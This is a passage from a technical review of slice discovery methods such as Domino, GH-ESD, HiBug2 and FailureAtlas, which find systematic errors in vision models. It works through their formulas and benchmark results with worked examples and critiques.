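where 1[ŷᵢ = c] is 1 if the network predicted class c and 0 otherwise. The label probabilities pⱼ follow the same rule, and the new variances are weighted averages too. The exponent γ appears only in the expectation step. The two steps repeat until L barely changes or the procedure reaches a maximum number of rounds.

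The published Domino code can also use the network's probabilities instead of a single predicted class, replacing qⱼ(ŷᵢ) with the average of qⱼ over the classes, weighted by those probabilities. A slice can then include images on which the network is right but unsure, as well as errors. The authors call the substitution naive because a list of probabilities is not a draw from qⱼ, but it keeps information that a single predicted class would lose.

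### What γ does to a borderline image

For example, a dataset might contain two slices of cars, A and B, of equal weight. The detector recognises most of the cars in A, which are photographed from inside, but misses most of those in B, which are driving off-road. The label "car" is equally probable in both slices, but the wrong prediction "not a car" has probability 0.1 in A and 0.8 in B.

The detector now misses a car whose embedding is equally likely under A and B. Slice B's share of the image is

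0.8^γ / (0.1^γ + 0.8^γ).

At γ = 1 this is 0.8/0.9, or 89%. At γ = 10, B is favoured by a factor of 8¹⁰, about a billion. The next column of the table shows what happens when the embedding is instead 100 times as likely under A, as it might be if the photograph shows a dashboard:

| γ | B's share, equally near both | B's share, embedding favours A by 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 89% | 7% |
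| 10 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At γ = 1, the missed dashboard stays in slice A with the other car interiors. This keeps the slice coherent but hides an error among images that the detector mostly gets right. At γ = 10, the dashboard moves to slice B with the off-road cars because the detector missed it too. Slice B then has a higher concentration of errors, but its images have less in common.

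A γ of 10 is less extreme than the factor of a billion makes it sound, because the embedding contributes many numbers. If both clouds have the same shape, an image's embedding is more likely under the cloud whose centre is closer. How much more likely depends on the difference between the squared distances to the two centres, with distance measured in standard deviations. A difference of about 4 cancels a factor of 8, and a difference of about 42 cancels a factor of 8¹⁰. With 128 numbers in the embedding, the squared distance of a slice's own members from its centre averages 128 and typically varies by about 16 either way. Ordinary variation between images can therefore easily outweigh the error at γ = 1.

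Eyuboglu and colleagues had the same difficulty when they added each image's loss to its embedding as an extra number and used ordinary clustering. This often failed to find error slices, probably because the other numbers outweighed the loss. They recommend lowering γ when the slices seem incoherent and raising it when the slices contain too few errors.

### Starting points and settings

Before fitting the model, Domino shortens long embeddings to 128 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), mainly to save time. PCA keeps the directions in which the images vary most. Domino gives each of the 128 numbers its own variance but ignores correlations between them, so it estimates 128 variances per slice instead of the 8,256 separate entries in a full covariance matrix.

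The saving matters for small slices because covariances are difficult to estimate when a cluster has too few points, according to *Gaussian mixture models*, a guide to scikit-learn, the library Domino's code builds on. The fitting procedure can diverge towards an infinite likelihood, for example if a cluster's Gaussian shrinks onto a single image. Domino's code guards against this by adding a constant to the variances.

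Expectation-maximisation can produce different results depending on where it starts. It is usually started from a k-means clustering of the embeddings, but in Domino this produced slices that mixed false alarms with correct answers. Eyuboglu and colleagues instead start from the confusion matrix, the table that sorts examples by true label and prediction. With two classes, it has four cells: correctly recognised cars, missed cars, false alarms and correctly rejected images. Domino assigns each initial cluster to one of these cells and adds a little random noise so that clusters from the same cell can diverge.

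Domino fits more clusters than it reports, because many of them contain mostly correct predictions. It ranks all the clusters by the total difference between their label and prediction probabilities, Σ_c |qⱼ(c) − pⱼ(c)|, and returns the highest-ranked ones.

This score can be zero even when every prediction in a cluster is wrong. A cluster of ten missed cars and ten false alarms, for example, scores zero because half of its labels are "car" and so are half of its predictions. Domino would find these errors only if it first separated the two types, which is another reason to start from the confusion matrix and give γ a high value.

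The settings vary a good deal between the experiments in the paper, the software package and the examples in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022):

| Setting | Paper's experiments | Package default | Car example | Necktie example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers kept by PCA | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Clusters fitted | 25 | 25 | 60 | 30 |
| γ | 10 | 1 | 40 | 20 |

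With its default γ, the package therefore gives errors much less weight than the method in the paper does. Its initialization also requires at least one cluster for each cell of the confusion matrix, so the default of 25 clusters allows at most five classes. A thousand-class ImageNet network would need a million clusters, so in practice users examine one class against all the others.

The function that assigns each image to exactly one slice also compares only the slices Domino returns, five by default, and picks the one with the largest share. An image that belongs almost entirely to one of the 20 discarded clusters therefore still ends up in a reported slice. Users can avoid this by working with the shares themselves and ignoring images whose shares are tiny in every returned slice.

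### Putting a slice into words

In the third step, Domino looks for a phrase that describes what sets a slice apart from the rest of its class. It averages the embeddings of the images in the slice, weighted by their shares, to get a slice prototype z̄_slice. It also averages all the images of the slice's most common class to get a class prototype z̄_class. Each candidate phrase with text embedding t then receives the score

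t · (z̄_slice − z̄_class),

and Domino returns the phrase with the highest score. (The paper describes z̄_slice as a weighted average, but its printed formula omits the division by the total weight.)

Suppose an embedding has just two numbers. The prototype for all cars is (0.9, 0.1), and the prototype for a slice of car interiors is (0.9, 0.3), so the difference is (0, 0.2).

| Phrase | t | Score with the slice prototype alone | Score after subtraction |
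|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a car" | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0 |
| "a photo of a dashboard" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| "a photo of a road" | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.54 | −0.12 |

With the subtraction, the top-scoring description is "a photo of a dashboard" rather than "a photo of a car", which is true of the slice but useless for debugging.

The candidate phrases come from a separate collection, so nobody has to caption the images. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues completed "a photo of" with each of the 10,000 most common words in English Wikipedia. For CelebA, they wrote about thirty templates, used the language model BERT to fill in the blanks and make 100,000 phrases, and kept the 10,000 that BERT scored as most plausible. The other candidates were doctors' reports, 159,830 for X-rays and 41,258 for EEGs.

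The formula describes how the slice differs from its class, which may not be why the network fails. In an example from *CB-SLICE*, Domino used the word "man" to name a group of women whom a classifier had mistaken for men, which restates the error without explaining it. The subtraction is probably the cause. If the network mistook these women for men because of features that CLIP also associates with men, subtracting the average woman from the slice prototype leaves a vector that points towards "man".

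### Errors of a car detector

To demonstrate the method, Eyuboglu and colleagues tested how well a standard ResNet18 trained on ImageNet told cars from everything else. Its AUC on the 50,000 validation images was 0.9977, but no threshold let it both find more than 85% of the cars and be right more than 85% of the time when it answered "car". At the usual threshold of 0.5 it made 155 errors, some of which seemed to be labeling mistakes. It is hard to spot patterns just by looking through all 155.

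Domino returned a slice of 15 images, mostly of cars that the network had missed or recognised with little confidence. The best descriptions referred to the inside of a car, which matched the images. Other slices showed cars off-road, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles. One slice had no apparent theme.

Whether such a slice matters depends on what the network is for. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, a shorter account by the same team, points out that a maker of self-driving cars might not care about missed car interiors, while a sports broadcaster would care about missed racing cars. The demonstration also cannot show which faults Domino overlooked, because nobody knows all of the detector's faults.

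### A benchmark with planted faults

Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore built networks with faults they knew about. They started from datasets that already had labels for many attributes or subclasses, picked a target for the network to predict and a slice on which it should fail, and altered the training data accordingly:

- For a rare slice, they reduced one subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class.
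- For a correlation slice, they selected images so that the target and another attribute had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8.
- For a noisy-label slice, they gave 1% to 30% of the images in one subclass the wrong label.

One CelebA network had to detect neckties, and the planted correlation was with glasses. To see how the selection works, suppose that half of the people should wear ties and half should wear glasses. If μ_y and μ_c are these two proportions and ρ is the desired correlation, the share of people with both must be

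μ_y μ_c + ρ √[μ_y(1 − μ_y) μ_c(1 − μ_c)].

For ρ = 0.8 this gives 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.45. Out of 10,000 people, 4,500 would wear both, 4,500 neither, 500 only a tie and 500 only glasses. (The paper's appendix leaves out the square root, probably by mistake. With these proportions, that version would produce a correlation of only 0.2.)

The resulting network correctly rejected 99.1% of people without ties. For those who also wore glasses, Eyuboglu and colleagues report 51.9%. Their printed code counts the share that the network got wrong, so the correct figure is probably 48.1%, but the fault is severe either way. Domino returned a slice of 69 images, nearly all of people with glasses and no tie, and its descriptions matched the slice.

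They repeated this procedure across photographs, X-rays and EEGs, and kept a case only if accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower inside the planted slice than outside it. This left 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained network and at least one known slice:

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
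| EEGs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Trained networks are realistic, but they can have faults that nobody planted. A method that finds one of these instead of the planted slice gets no credit. To avoid this, Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated networks by drawing predictions at random. For photographs, the simulated network was right 40% of the time inside the planted slice and 75% outside it. Its other errors were scattered at random, so there was probably no second slice to find. But these tests are easier, because the 35-point gap is much larger than the ten points required of a trained network.

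The evaluators score each method by precision-at-10. Each method fits its slices on the validation data and applies them to separate test data. The evaluators then take the ten images that most clearly belong to each returned slice, count how many belong to the planted slice, and keep the best score among the returned slices. In the necktie example, all ten people wore glasses and no tie, so the score was 100%. Precision-at-10 does not measure how much of the planted slice a method has found, because ten correct images score 100% whether the slice has 20 members or 2,000.

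### How many slices Domino found and named

Domino identified 36% of the 1,235 planted slices, while earlier methods identified no more than 23%. Rare slices were generally the hardest to find, and all slices were harder to find when the planted fault was weak. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reran Domino on 886 of the benchmark's settings, where it came second to the paper's own method.

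For photographs, the team also checked how often Domino ranked the name of the planted slice, or a synonym, above the thousands of other candidates:

| Slice type | Name ranked first | Name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

Guessing would almost never succeed with this many candidates, so the naming step recovers information about the faults. But the test favours Domino because the planted slices came from labelled categories, so each already had a short name. A real fault might involve an unusual camera angle or a combination of conditions that no phrase on the list describes, and Domino would still return a phrase. The paper's examples of successful descriptions for photographs also come only from settings where the right name was among the top five.

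### Does the embedding need language?

The vision-language embeddings are necessary for naming the slices, but their value for finding them is less clear. To test it, Eyuboglu and colleagues kept the mixture model the same and changed only the embedding. With simulated networks, the mean precision-at-10 was:

| Data | Vision-language embedding | Best embedding trained without text |
|---|---|---|
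| Photographs | 0.570 (CLIP) | about 0.48 (BiT) |
| Chest X-rays | 0.765 (ConVIRT) | 0.695 (BiT) |
| EEGs | 0.697 (trained on EEGs and reports) | 0.532 (seizure classifier) |

With trained networks and photographs, however, CLIP and BiT performed equally well, both scoring nearly 15 percentage points higher than the classifier's own embedding. So for the realistic networks in the largest part of the benchmark, the gain came from using a strong outside embedding, whether or not its training had included text. Jain and colleagues similarly found that their support vector machines worked almost as well with Inception embeddings as with CLIP's.

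Stanford AI Lab nevertheless lists the advantage of vision-language embeddings as a key finding and puts it at 9 percentage points or more. The advantage was that large for simulated networks on photographs, but not for trained networks. On X-rays, it was only 7 points even with simulated networks.

Another weakness of the X-ray comparison is that the two encoders were trained on different kinds of images. ConVIRT was trained on X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR, the hospital collection that also supplied the test images, although from different patients, while BiT was trained on ordinary photographs. ConVIRT's advantage could therefore come from training on X-rays rather than from the text. A fairer test would compare it with an encoder trained on the same X-rays without their reports.

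The classifier's own embedding did much better on correlation slices than on the other types. On X-rays, it was competitive with the vision-language embeddings for correlation slices but the worst choice for rare subgroups and noisy labels. A network that uses glasses to predict ties has to represent glasses somewhere, so its embedding is likely to separate people with glasses from people without them. But the network may never have learned to distinguish a rare subgroup.

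### When a confusion matrix is enough

Eyuboglu and colleagues also kept the vision-language embedding fixed and compared ways of dividing it up. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, the error-aware mixture model had a mean precision-at-10 of 0.639. They describe this as a 105% improvement over the runner-up, GEORGE, which implies that GEORGE scored about 0.31.

On correlation slices in photographs, however, a much simpler method performed best. It sorts the images into the cells of the confusion matrix and returns each cell as a slice, without using an embedding. Correlation slices were the most common type of fault in the benchmark, making up 520 of the 984 photograph settings. The simple method also did well on correlation slices in X-rays and EEGs.

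The necktie example shows why. Among the 5,000 people without ties, 500 wear glasses. Suppose the network wrongly reports a tie on half of those 500 (250 people) and on 1% of the other 4,500 (45 people). Then 85% of the false alarms belong to the planted slice, so anyone who looks at them will see mostly people with glasses.

The same approach fails on a rare subgroup. If a class has 10,000 images, 500 of them in the subgroup, and the network misses 40% of the subgroup and 10% of the rest, then 200 misses are in the subgroup and 950 are outside it. Only 17% of the misses are in the subgroup, so finding it requires some measure of which images are alike.

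Domino's naming formula requires only a group of images and a class to compare them with, so one could apply it directly to the false alarms without fitting the mixture model. This could help identify what the false alarms share, since a confusion matrix does not show this and a person may not notice a feature subtler than glasses.

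## How are faults found in object detectors, image generators and language models?

Domino gives each image one embedding, which suits a classifier, since it also gives each image one label. An object detector draws a labelled box around every object it finds. If a street photograph shows ten cars and the detector finds nine, an embedding of the whole photograph cannot show which car the detector missed.

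One workaround is to mark an image as wrong if it contains any error. But if a detector misses 10% of objects at random and each image shows ten objects, 65% of the images contain a miss, so the mark barely separates hard scenes from easy ones. *GH-ESD* tested this workaround with FACTS, which clusters CLIP embeddings, and found a precision-at-10 of only 0.28 on a benchmark of known error slices.

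Whether a generated picture is correct depends on the prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Failure Atlas* that the image generator SDXL Turbo draws a paper airplane when prompted for a paper helicopter. The result is a good picture of a paper airplane, so its embedding will probably lie among those of correct pictures.

Text answers raise a similar problem. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 placed Montreal north of London and advised going south from Ulaanbaatar to Paris. Both answers are wrong, perhaps because the model associates cold cities with the north. But a text embedding may group the two questions with others about travel, including ones the model answered correctly.

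### Describing the group first

Many later methods reverse Domino's order. They start with a description such as "stop sign covered in snow", gather cases that match it, and then measure how often the model fails on them. In *HiBug2*, Chen and colleagues call the older approach "slice-then-tag" and the newer one "tag-then-slice". Starting from a description makes the group coherent, as long as the cases really match it.

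An early example is AdaVision, which Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, designed for use by a person. The user types a description, and CLIP retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with text. The user marks a few of them as passed, failed or off-topic. The next search combines the description's embedding t with a randomly weighted average v of up to three images, preferably failures:

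q = [sin((1 − λ)α) v + sin(λα) t] / sin α,

where α is the angle between v and t, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the search uses only the description, and at λ = 0 only the images. The results therefore drift towards pictures that resemble earlier failures. GPT-3 suggests further topics based on those with high failure rates.

Forty people with graduate-level training used AdaVision to test a classifier, a commercial object detector and a captioning model. They found nearly twice as many failures with it as with a version without the adaptive search and suggestions. For example, the detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

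Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision's descriptions with Domino's. If a description identifies a real fault, the model should often fail on new images that match it. For six ImageNet classes, the failure rates on new images were:

| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, phrases from BERT | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions from OFA | 7.3% | 25.5% |
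| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

These figures leave out the 62% of Domino's BERT phrases and 33% of its OFA captions that were nonsensical or did not mention the class, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". But the comparison favours AdaVision in one respect, because its users had searched the collection that supplied the test images, while Domino had only ImageNet's 50 validation images per class, on which a strong classifier makes few errors. Gao and colleagues did exclude from the test any pictures that the users had already seen.

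Gao and colleagues then retrained ViT-H/14 on 600 images from the AdaVision topics. Accuracy on new images of these topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, compared with 82.5% after retraining on generic images of the same classes. They also checked for the side effects that Li and colleagues found in other repairs. For example, after retraining the model on images of bananas on kitchen counters, they tested it on images of microwaves in kitchens. Accuracy on 19 such contrasting topics did not fall.

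### Tagging a whole dataset

AdaVision requires human effort, so other methods tag images automatically. *PRIME* (2023) examines how a classifier performs when combinations of tags are present or absent, and describes each failure with a minimal set of tags. HiBug2 has a GPT model propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, partly by comparing pairs of images. The GPT model then tags every image, and HiBug2 searches for combinations of tags on which the model being tested performs poorly.

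With 20 attributes of four tags each, there are 72,960 ways to combine three tags from different attributes. HiBug2 doesn't have to check them all, because adding a tag can never increase the number of matching images. If "white" and "lying down" together match fewer than ten images, HiBug2 can skip every longer combination that contains both. This and other shortcuts made the search for four-tag slices about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

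HiBug2 counts a combination as an error slice if the model's performance on it is more than 0.2 below the overall level. It found 1,086 such slices for a ResNet18 that classifies five kinds of bear, and between 2,014 and 4,808 for each of four detectors of cars and pedestrians. Some of these are probably due to chance. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, about 5% of random groups of ten images will have an accuracy below 58%. Many combinations also overlap, so a single fault can be counted hundreds of times.

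The four detectors shared an average of 86% of their worst slices, compared with 31% for three classifiers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the detectors' failures mostly reflect how hard the task is.

### When the tags are wrong

Chen and colleagues argue that occasional tagging errors hardly matter, because a few misplaced images barely change a slice's average. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, show when this is false. Let S be the true slice, C the group that the tagger selects, and e an error by the model under test. Then

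P(e | C) = p · P(e | C, S) + (1 − p) · P(e | C, not S),

where p is the share of tagged objects that really belong to the slice. Suppose a detector misses 40% of pedestrians in dark clothes and 10% of the others. If only half of the tags are right, the measured rate is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%, so the fault looks much milder than it is.

If people check a sample of the tags, one can correct the estimate. Let q be the share of untagged objects that really lie outside the slice. The corrected rate is

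[q · P(e | C) − (1 − p) · P(e | not C)] / (p + q − 1).

With q = 0.95, the detector misses 11.5% of the untagged pedestrians, and the formula gives back the true 40%.

The correction assumes that the tagger's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but both may fail on the same dim or half-hidden figures. Suppose everyone tagged as wearing dark clothes does wear them, but the tagger fails to tag half of the people who do. The detector misses 20% of the tagged people and 60% of those in dark clothes who weren't tagged. Its true miss rate for people in dark clothes is 40%, but the measured rate is 20%, and the correction leaves it at 20% because every tag is right.

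Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this assumption does not always hold. They can correct for this by adding terms, but estimating those terms takes extensive human effort. They tag images with CLIP, which recognises attributes such as age well in portraits but less well in street scenes, where pedestrians may be distant or partly hidden.

### From a proposed fault to a verified slice

Separate tags also lose the relations between objects. "Bicycle" and "occluded" do not say what is hiding the bicycle. *GH-ESD* therefore tests whole phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", on individual objects. Here is how it can find that a detector mistakes dumpsters for trucks:

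1. A language model lists situations in which a detector might mistake something else for a truck. One of its answers is "Dumpsters or large bins that look like a truck". Further hypotheses come from captions of objects in the dataset.
2. For each region that the detector labelled "truck", a vision-language model decides whether the region fits the phrase. Its raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" give a matching score, c = exp(z_yes) / [exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)]. If the raw scores are 2 and 0, then c = 0.88.
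3. The program discards regions with c below 0.5, sorts the rest and slides a window along them. Within each window it fits a straight line that relates errors to matching scores. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

Suppose five regions have matching scores of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The first two are real trucks and the other three are dumpsters, so the errors are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The slope is 3, and the hypothesis passes. The dumpster hypothesis also passed in the actual experiments, where its ten best matches were all dumpsters that a detector had mistaken for trucks. The hypothesis "very distant cars" failed because the errors did not rise consistently with the matching score.

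The threshold is lenient when a window contains few objects. If two errors fall at random among the five regions above, the slope exceeds 0.2 in four out of ten arrangements. Taking the steepest of many windows makes it even more likely that the test is passed by chance. A stricter version requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the slope test, so the leniency seems to have done little harm on this benchmark.

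The benchmark, GESD, contains about 12,000 images from three public datasets. Three computer vision researchers studied the pooled errors of four detectors and one segmentation model, and defined 21 error slices for each task. Annotators then spent 1,500 person-hours matching individual errors to these slices. For the detectors, the average precision among each slice's top examples was:

| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
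|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS, adapted | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug, adapted | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

GH-ESD and HiBug2 are nearly equal on the top five examples, but GH-ESD stays accurate further down the ranking. It also produced far fewer slices, 102 against 3,666. A language model classed 74% of GH-ESD's slices as matching a known fault, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. On segmentation, GH-ESD's precision-at-10 was 0.805, with no other method for comparison.

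GESD is easier than a real debugging task because all wrong predictions outside its defined slices were replaced with the correct answers, leaving no unknown faults. In one segmentation slice, the model drew the outlines of partly hidden airplanes too large. The best-matching phrase was "airplanes with custom paint jobs", which reached a precision of 0.9 even though it has nothing to do with the fault. This may be because a phrase that picks out airplanes can score well when almost every remaining airplane error belongs to one slice.

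### Letting experts test their own ideas

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a tool for checking object detectors, also uses clustering, but on different inputs. For each detection, it embeds the box and a region twice the size, then joins the two embeddings. The larger region helps explain errors such as a detector mistaking a motorcycle sidecar full of barrels for a car. VISLIX clusters the false alarms and misses, and two language models exchange messages about the pictures and write an explanation for each cluster.

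Experts can then propose slices of their own. In a study with six engineers and researchers, one expert suspected that a car detector had trouble with snow and searched for "Car in the snow weather". On the resulting slice, the detector had a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, compared with about 0.80 and 0.78 overall. It raised five false alarms and missed eight cars, which together with these figures implies only three correct detections.

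The slice may also look worse than it should, because VISLIX searches only the explanations of errors and then adds correct detections whose embeddings are close enough to those of the errors. It may therefore leave out snowy cars that the detector found easily. A fair test would use the same rule to select all snowy cars, whether or not the detector found them.

People can still find groups the clustering misses. Another expert noticed a dense group of pictures of people with horses that VISLIX had not reported, and the person detector's precision on them was only 0.32. The written explanations are less dependable. One attributed false alarms for dogs to towels and pillows, but Yan and colleagues think the detector had more likely found only part of the dog.

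### Searching an image generator's prompts

Researchers can test an image generator on any prompt without collecting photographs first. *Failure Atlas* combines 758 things, such as "dog" or "table", with up to two of 437 attributes, such as "wooden" or "jumping". It generates 25 pictures for each combination and has a vision-language model answer multiple-choice questions about them. The combination is an error slice if the success rate is below 80%.

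About 7.36 million combinations are possible, so FailureAtlas starts with single things and adds attributes one at a time. If the generator fails on "dog", the search skips "jumping dog" and everything else involving dogs. This assumes that more detailed prompts are harder, which is usually but not always true. FailureAtlas also uses a small network to predict which combinations will fail and tests those first, which roughly doubled the speed at which it found failures.

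The main experiments used two older generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 2022 and SDXL Turbo from 2023:

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5, failed / tested | SDXL Turbo, failed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| Thing only | 162 / 758 | 91 / 758 |
| One attribute | 113,418 / 134,816 | 108,111 / 150,170 |
| Two attributes | 133,850 / 303,893 | 331,740 / 889,487 |

The better generator, SDXL Turbo, has more error slices in total (439,942 against 247,430) because it fails later, so the search skips fewer of the longer prompts. The totals are therefore not a good way to rank generators. Newer models had similar faults in a few case studies. For example, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato when the prompt asked for a pink one.

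The judge's mistakes could account for many of the failures. Its answers matched people's on 96% of things and 84% of attributes (86% according to the paper's appendix). Suppose it wrongly rejects 4% of correct things and 16% of correct attributes. If a picture must pass every question, a perfect generator would succeed on 0.96 × 0.84 = 81% of pictures with one attribute and 68% with two, which is below the threshold. The paper's definition also allows the success rate to be an average over the questions, which would give 88% for two attributes.

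Random variation also causes errors, since a combination with a true success rate of 85% has a 16% chance of scoring below 80% in a sample of 25 pictures. Chen and colleagues report that adding more pictures changes the average success rate by less than 0.6 percentage points, but errors in individual combinations can cancel out in that average.

### Training a questioner

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, train one model to find questions that another gets wrong. The questioner looks at a photograph and writes questions, the model under test answers them, and a third model checks both. The questioner then adjusts its weights to earn more of the reward

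R = a(d + f) · V · (1 − C) − b(1 − V).

V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A valid question is therefore rewarded only when the model answers it wrongly, and an invalid one receives the penalty b. The term d is higher when the question differs in meaning from earlier successful questions about the same photograph. The term f is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of stored questions with the same first two words. If d = 0.4, the reward for a successful question is 1.4a when no stored question has the same first two words and 0.5a when nine do.

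On 1,000 photographs, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave wrong answers to 47.6% of the trained questioner's valid questions, compared with 32.2% for the untrained questioner and 39.9% for ConMe, the strongest method without this kind of training. The trained questioner's rate rose to 50.7% when it was first trained on existing collections of hard questions.

When Jain and colleagues removed both diversity terms from the reward, the failure rate reached 66.7%, but the questions became repetitive, with openings such as "How many". A high failure rate can therefore mean that the questioner keeps exploiting one weakness. The questions covered 126 skills with the full reward and 108 without the diversity terms.

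These rates depend on another model, Gemini 3 Flash, which graded the final answers. People agreed with it on correctness in 75% of the cases they checked. If it misgraded 25% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, a measured rate of 47.6% would correspond to a true rate of about 45%, and 32.2% to only about 14%. The order of the methods would stay the same, but it could change if the trained questioner had learned to write questions whose answers the judge tends to misgrade. Jain and colleagues used a different judge in training, which reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the two judges may share weaknesses.

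The larger, stronger Qwen3-VL-8B failed less often, on 29.4% of the same questioner's questions. A larger questioner raised this failure rate to 39.0%. All three models tested still had difficulty reading logos and signs.

### Asking people about a few cases

Human labels can also help when a group is hard to describe in words. Zhang and colleagues study how to find the rest of a slice when a person can confirm only a few of its members. A simple classifier uses a language model's embedding of each text to estimate the probability that the text belongs to the slice. A person labels the text whose probability is closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. The program adds that label to the training data and repeats the process.

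The test used online comments from a toxicity dataset and embeddings from Llama 3.1 8B. For the slice "disagree", a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of 12,504. A linear classifier needed 3,500 labels to reach 81.0% on the raw embeddings, but reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels on features from a sparse autoencoder. Slices linked to identity, such as comments about women or Christians, generally took fewer labels than slices based on readers' reactions, probably because they contain more telltale words.

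These results concern finding members of a known group, which is only part of finding a fault. Zhang and colleagues took the slices from the dataset's labels and did not report whether a toxicity classifier does worse on them. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret without the size of each slice. If 80% of the comments lay outside a slice, a method that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate.

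### Fixed datasets and new test cases

Searching a fixed dataset can show how common a fault is if the data resemble those the model will be used on. It cannot find a fault that the data do not contain, and it provides little evidence about rare ones, as with the three correct detections in the snow. HiBug2 tries to address this by replacing a tag in a known error slice with a similar one, or by having GPT suggest new combinations. Performance on the predicted slices was 7.6% to 64.6% below the overall level, depending on the task and method.

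Generating test cases makes rare cases easy to test but doesn't show how often they come up. FailureAtlas can test paper helicopters as easily as dogs, and it counts each as one slice even if people rarely ask for paper helicopters. Its vocabulary also limits each prompt to one kind of thing, so the search cannot discover that a generator mixes up the colours of a cat and a dog in the same picture. AdaVision is less restricted because its users can type anything, but it can only test what CLIP can retrieve. Gao and colleagues note that retrieval gets worse as descriptions become more complex, and that the image collection may not suit medical or satellite images.

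When a language model proposes possible faults, suggesting a false one matters less than missing a real one, because a sound test will reject the false one after some computing time, but no later step will reveal the one it missed. In GH-ESD, hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge alone had a precision-at-10 of 0.62, those from the dataset alone 0.21, and those from both together 0.73. Most of the method's success therefore came from faults that a language model could guess without seeing the images. A fault peculiar to one detector would be harder to guess.

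Errors in matching or judging are more serious because they change the measured failure rate. Testing more cases does not remove them if the judge makes the same mistake each time. The most direct remedy is for people to check a random sample of both the reported failures and the reported successes, since checking only the reported failures would not reveal failures the judge missed.

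## How often do slice discovery methods recover faults planted by researchers?

A slice discovery method can miss a real fault or report a false one. To count the misses, researchers need a complete list of the model's faults, which nobody has for a network trained on real data. Plumb and colleagues point out that making one would require checking every coherent group of images in the dataset. False reports are just as hard to count, because a group that matches no known fault may be a new fault or no fault at all.

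Some evaluations avoid the problem by reporting only the error rates of the returned groups, but this can mislead. In the example of zebras with people, the model got every returned picture wrong but was 90% accurate on the whole group. If the model is also 90% accurate on everything else, the group is not an error slice. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) reports that, in practice, models that do badly on a discovered slice often do not do badly on the complete slice for the same concept.

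### Drawings with known faults

Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a test in which they create both the images and the faults. A ResNet18 classifies simple drawings by whether they contain a square. The drawings may also contain circles, rectangles and text. In each dataset, six to eight features vary, such as the colour of the square or the presence of a circle.

Each dataset has one to three planted slices, each defined by five to seven features. One slice might be drawings with a small orange square and blue text on a grey background. If every feature takes one of two values equally often, a five-feature slice covers about one image in 32, and a seven-feature slice covers about one in 128.

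The team planted the faults by giving every training image in these slices the wrong label. The resulting networks were about 99% accurate outside the planted slices and wrong on almost every image inside them, so there could be few other faults. The main test has 100 configurations, each with its own dataset, network and planted slices.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Let S be a planted slice and G a group that a method returns. The blindspot precision is the share of G that lies in S,

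|G ∩ S| / |G|.

If this is at least 0.8, G belongs to S. The blindspot recall is the share of S that appears in all the groups belonging to it, taken together. If this is also at least 0.8, the method has covered S. Pooling the groups means that a method can cover "zebras" by returning "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" separately. Two rates then summarise the result:

- The discovery rate is the fraction of planted slices that the method covers.
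- The false discovery rate is the fraction of returned groups that belong to no planted slice.

Suppose a network has two planted slices, of 100 and 50 images, and a method returns four groups that do not overlap:

| Group, in order of rank | Images | From slice 1 | From slice 2 | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 54 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 4 | 0.10 |
| C | 40 | 36 | 0 | 0.90 |
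| D | 60 | 0 | 30 | 0.50 |

Groups A and C belong to slice 1 and together contain 90 of its 100 images, so the method has covered that slice. No group belongs to slice 2, so the discovery rate is 1/2. The false discovery rate is 2/4 because groups B and D belong to neither slice.

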